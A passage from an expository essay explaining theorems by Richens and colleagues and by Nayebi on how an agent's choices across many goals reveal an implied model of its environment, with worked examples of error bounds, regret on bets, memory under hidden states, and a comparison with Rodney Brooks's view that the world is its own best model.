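| 0.9 | 0.316 | 0.100 |

An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 501 must have about as accurate a model as one that achieves nine tenths of it at depth 51. But the bound is loose for rare events. If P is 0.01, the error at depth 51 with a failure rate of 0.1 can be as large as 0.021, about twice P, so an agent could treat such an event as impossible and still satisfy the bound.

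Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the method still worked well on average.

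These agents planned with a model they had learned from the random steps. The method didn't have access to that model, so the experiment fairly tests whether choices can reveal one. But it isn't evidence that agents built without an explicit model acquire one anyway; only the theorem supports that claim.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

The error bound is useless when the depth is 1. Richens and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that this isn't a weakness of their proof, because agents with only immediate goals don't need a model. Even if such an agent always chooses the best action for its immediate goal, its choices place no limit on any transition probability.

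Suppose the robot only ever has to open the door on its next attempt, by pushing or pulling. If it pushes, an observer learns that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling. But both could work 1% of the time, or 99%, because the robot only needs to know which action is best, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove the general case in the same way, using environments where every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

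This result doesn't apply directly to prediction games, where forecasters have to announce their probabilities. A forecaster who accurately gives the chance of each next state after each action has already revealed the transition probabilities, so nobody needs bets to infer them. A forecaster who announces only the most likely next state is more like the robot. The theorem also shows only that nobody can infer a model from the success of an agent with immediate goals; the agent may still have one.

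Even the agents with distant goals may not need a full causal model. Suppose an agent's actions today affect both tomorrow's air pressure and tomorrow's storms. To plan well, it has to know how likely each combination of pressure and storms is after each action, but not whether the pressure causes the storms or the storms cause the pressure. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changes to the environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed one.

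### Average performance and hidden states

The 2025 theorem requires an agent to do reasonably well on every goal, to choose without randomness and to see the whole state. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results without these requirements. Its basic tool is a bet on whether an event will happen. If the event's probability is m above or below one half, and the agent makes the wrong bet with probability w, its regret as a share of the best possible success rate is

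regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If an event has a probability of 0.8, for example, the best agent wins 80% of the time. An agent that bets the wrong way a fifth of the time wins 68% of the time, so its regret is 15%. If the probability is 0.51, an agent that always bets the wrong way has a regret of only 4%. An agent with low average regret therefore rarely bets the wrong way when the odds are clear, but it may often do so when they are nearly even.

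For bets like the one about the door, this puts a limit on the average error in the transition probabilities, though the guarantee is weaker than before. With 250 attempts per goal and an average regret of 0.05, the limit is roughly 0.2, compared with 0.033 for the agent that never falls more than 10% short on any goal.

An agent that can't see the whole state may need memory. Suppose it sees a low barometer reading on two mornings, and on one of them it saw somebody push the mercury down. The probability of a storm is 0.723 on the ordinary morning and 0.31 after the tampering, so the agent should bet on a storm in the first case and against one in the second. If it has forgotten the tampering, it has to treat both mornings alike. Its best option is then to bet on a storm both times, which gives it no regret on the ordinary morning and a regret of 55% on the other. An agent whose average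 regret over the two mornings is below 27% must therefore remember something that distinguishes them.

An observer can estimate the probabilities of events from an agent's choices by offering it a choice between betting on each event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then varying that chance. A single bet on each event is not enough, because probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 call for the same bet. If the observer uses K evenly spaced lotteries and the agent's average regret is r, the average squared error in the estimated probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.15.

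Under these theorems, an agent's choices can reveal the effects of interventions, provided that choosing an action amounts to intervening, but they don't generally reveal counterfactuals. Suppose a lamp has two buttons and lights up half the time, whichever button someone presses. In one version, a hidden coin toss decides whether the lamp will light, and the buttons make no difference. In another, the coin toss decides which of the two buttons will work. If someone presses the left button and the lamp lights up, the right button would also have lit it in the first version, but not in the second. An agent can know that each button lights the lamp half the time without knowing whether the other button would have lit it on this occasion.

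Agents also do not need to learn distinctions that their tasks never test. Nayebi says explicitly that different families of tasks require different knowledge. Wentworth makes the same point about the note, which needs only one word if all the decisions are about umbrellas.

Nayebi cites several other extensions from 2026. Santiago Cifuentes extended the 2025 result to random choices and partial observation, although, by Nayebi's account, its goals still refer to things the agent can fully observe. Alfred Harwood and two colleagues studied how much information the behaviour of a reward-maximising agent contains about its environment. Khimya Khetarpal and colleagues studied partial world models, which cover only some of what an agent could do. This is probably closer to the case of real agents, which have no use for the probability of every possible result of every action.

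### Implied by behaviour or represented inside

The theorems show that an observer could calculate a model from an agent's choices, but not that the agent contains that model in a form it could consult. The environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. Asking about 26 limits for each combination makes 52,000 questions, and a lookup table could hold the correct choices. An observer could calculate all the transition probabilities from this table, but the table wouldn't list any of them, and a machine using it would do nothing like imagining what might happen.

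Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They say their theorem proves that the agent's policy, meaning its choices for every goal and history, encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theory of rational choice has the same gap. If someone's preferences between bets are consistent in certain ways, an observer can work out numbers that measure how much they value each outcome, but the person needn't have these numbers in mind.

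An agent that can achieve a huge variety of goals can't rely on a lookup table with a separate answer for each, because the number of possible combinations of sub-goals grows too quickly. It has to calculate its choices from something more compact, and a model of the environment is an obvious candidate. The theorems don't prove this, though, and an agent might instead combine many small rules, as the Othello network seems to.

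An agent might also have a perfect model of the transition probabilities but plan badly, so an observer who looked only at its choices would underestimate the model. Richens and colleagues point out that probes of the agent's internals might still find it. The theorems have the advantage of applying to any agent that performs well enough, even if nobody can examine its inner workings.

The same caution applies to some of the names in Nayebi's paper. One result, presented as "informational modularity", proves that when tasks fall into separate groups, the agent's memory must keep the distinctions that each group requires. A memory without separate parts could do this just as well as one with them. Another result shows that if the right bet depends on which of several regimes is in force, a successful agent must keep track of the regime. The paper compares such memories to emotions, in the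 sense of internal states that influence behaviour across many tasks, and says that this isn't a claim about feelings. The proof shows only that the agent's memory must differ between regimes when the difference matters.

### Which agents meet the conditions

The 2025 proof depends on unusual goals, such as having a door open at most 14 times in 25 pushes, so it doesn't show that every agent that completes long tasks must have an accurate world model. Someone might follow 51 steps to assemble a cupboard without ever having to choose between plans based on a probability. Completing that task doesn't reveal how often each step would fail, even though it has as many sub-goals as the bet about the door.

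Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small set of simple goals, and that other sets would probably work too, so an agent doesn't have to succeed at every possible goal. But researchers would still have to check that a particular agent does well on a suitable set, and high scores on other tasks wouldn't be enough. The theorems also don't apply to the network that predicted orbits without learning a law of force, because nobody required it to choose actions or cope with interventions.

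The 2025 theorem also assumes a simple environment, a fixed and finite world that the agent sees completely. Richens and colleagues expect more realistic environments to place even stronger demands on agents. They say that agents may have to keep learning as they act when nobody can learn an adequate model in advance. That seems plausible, but a theorem about a world with fixed probabilities can't establish it.

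### Can the world be its own model?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* that the world is its own best model. A robot doesn't need an internal map of a room if it can keep looking at the room. Brooks and his colleagues at MIT built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, each connected fairly directly to the robot's sensors. One robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices.

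Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks. They acknowledge that agents without explicit models can now do a wide range of tasks, which supports his view. But they argue that an agent must learn a model to achieve varied, distant goals, and that this removes a major reason for building agents without one.

The theorem doesn't refute Brooks's claim about how to build robots. He objected to explicit representations that a robot consults before it acts, while the theorem is about information that an observer could extract from the robot's choices. A robot made entirely of simple behaviours could satisfy the theorem if those behaviours led to the right choices.

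It does identify a kind of task for which looking is not enough. The robot at the sticky door has to press a button before it pushes, so it needs the probability before it can see the result. If it could push the door 25 times first and then choose the button, it would only have to count the openings, and its success would show nothing about what it knew in advance.

Many ordinary tasks don't require this kind of commitment. If a robot looking for drink cans finds an empty desk, it can turn round, having lost only a little time. But Richens and colleagues suggest that animals may often have faced choices they couldn't practise, because a wrong choice would have killed them.
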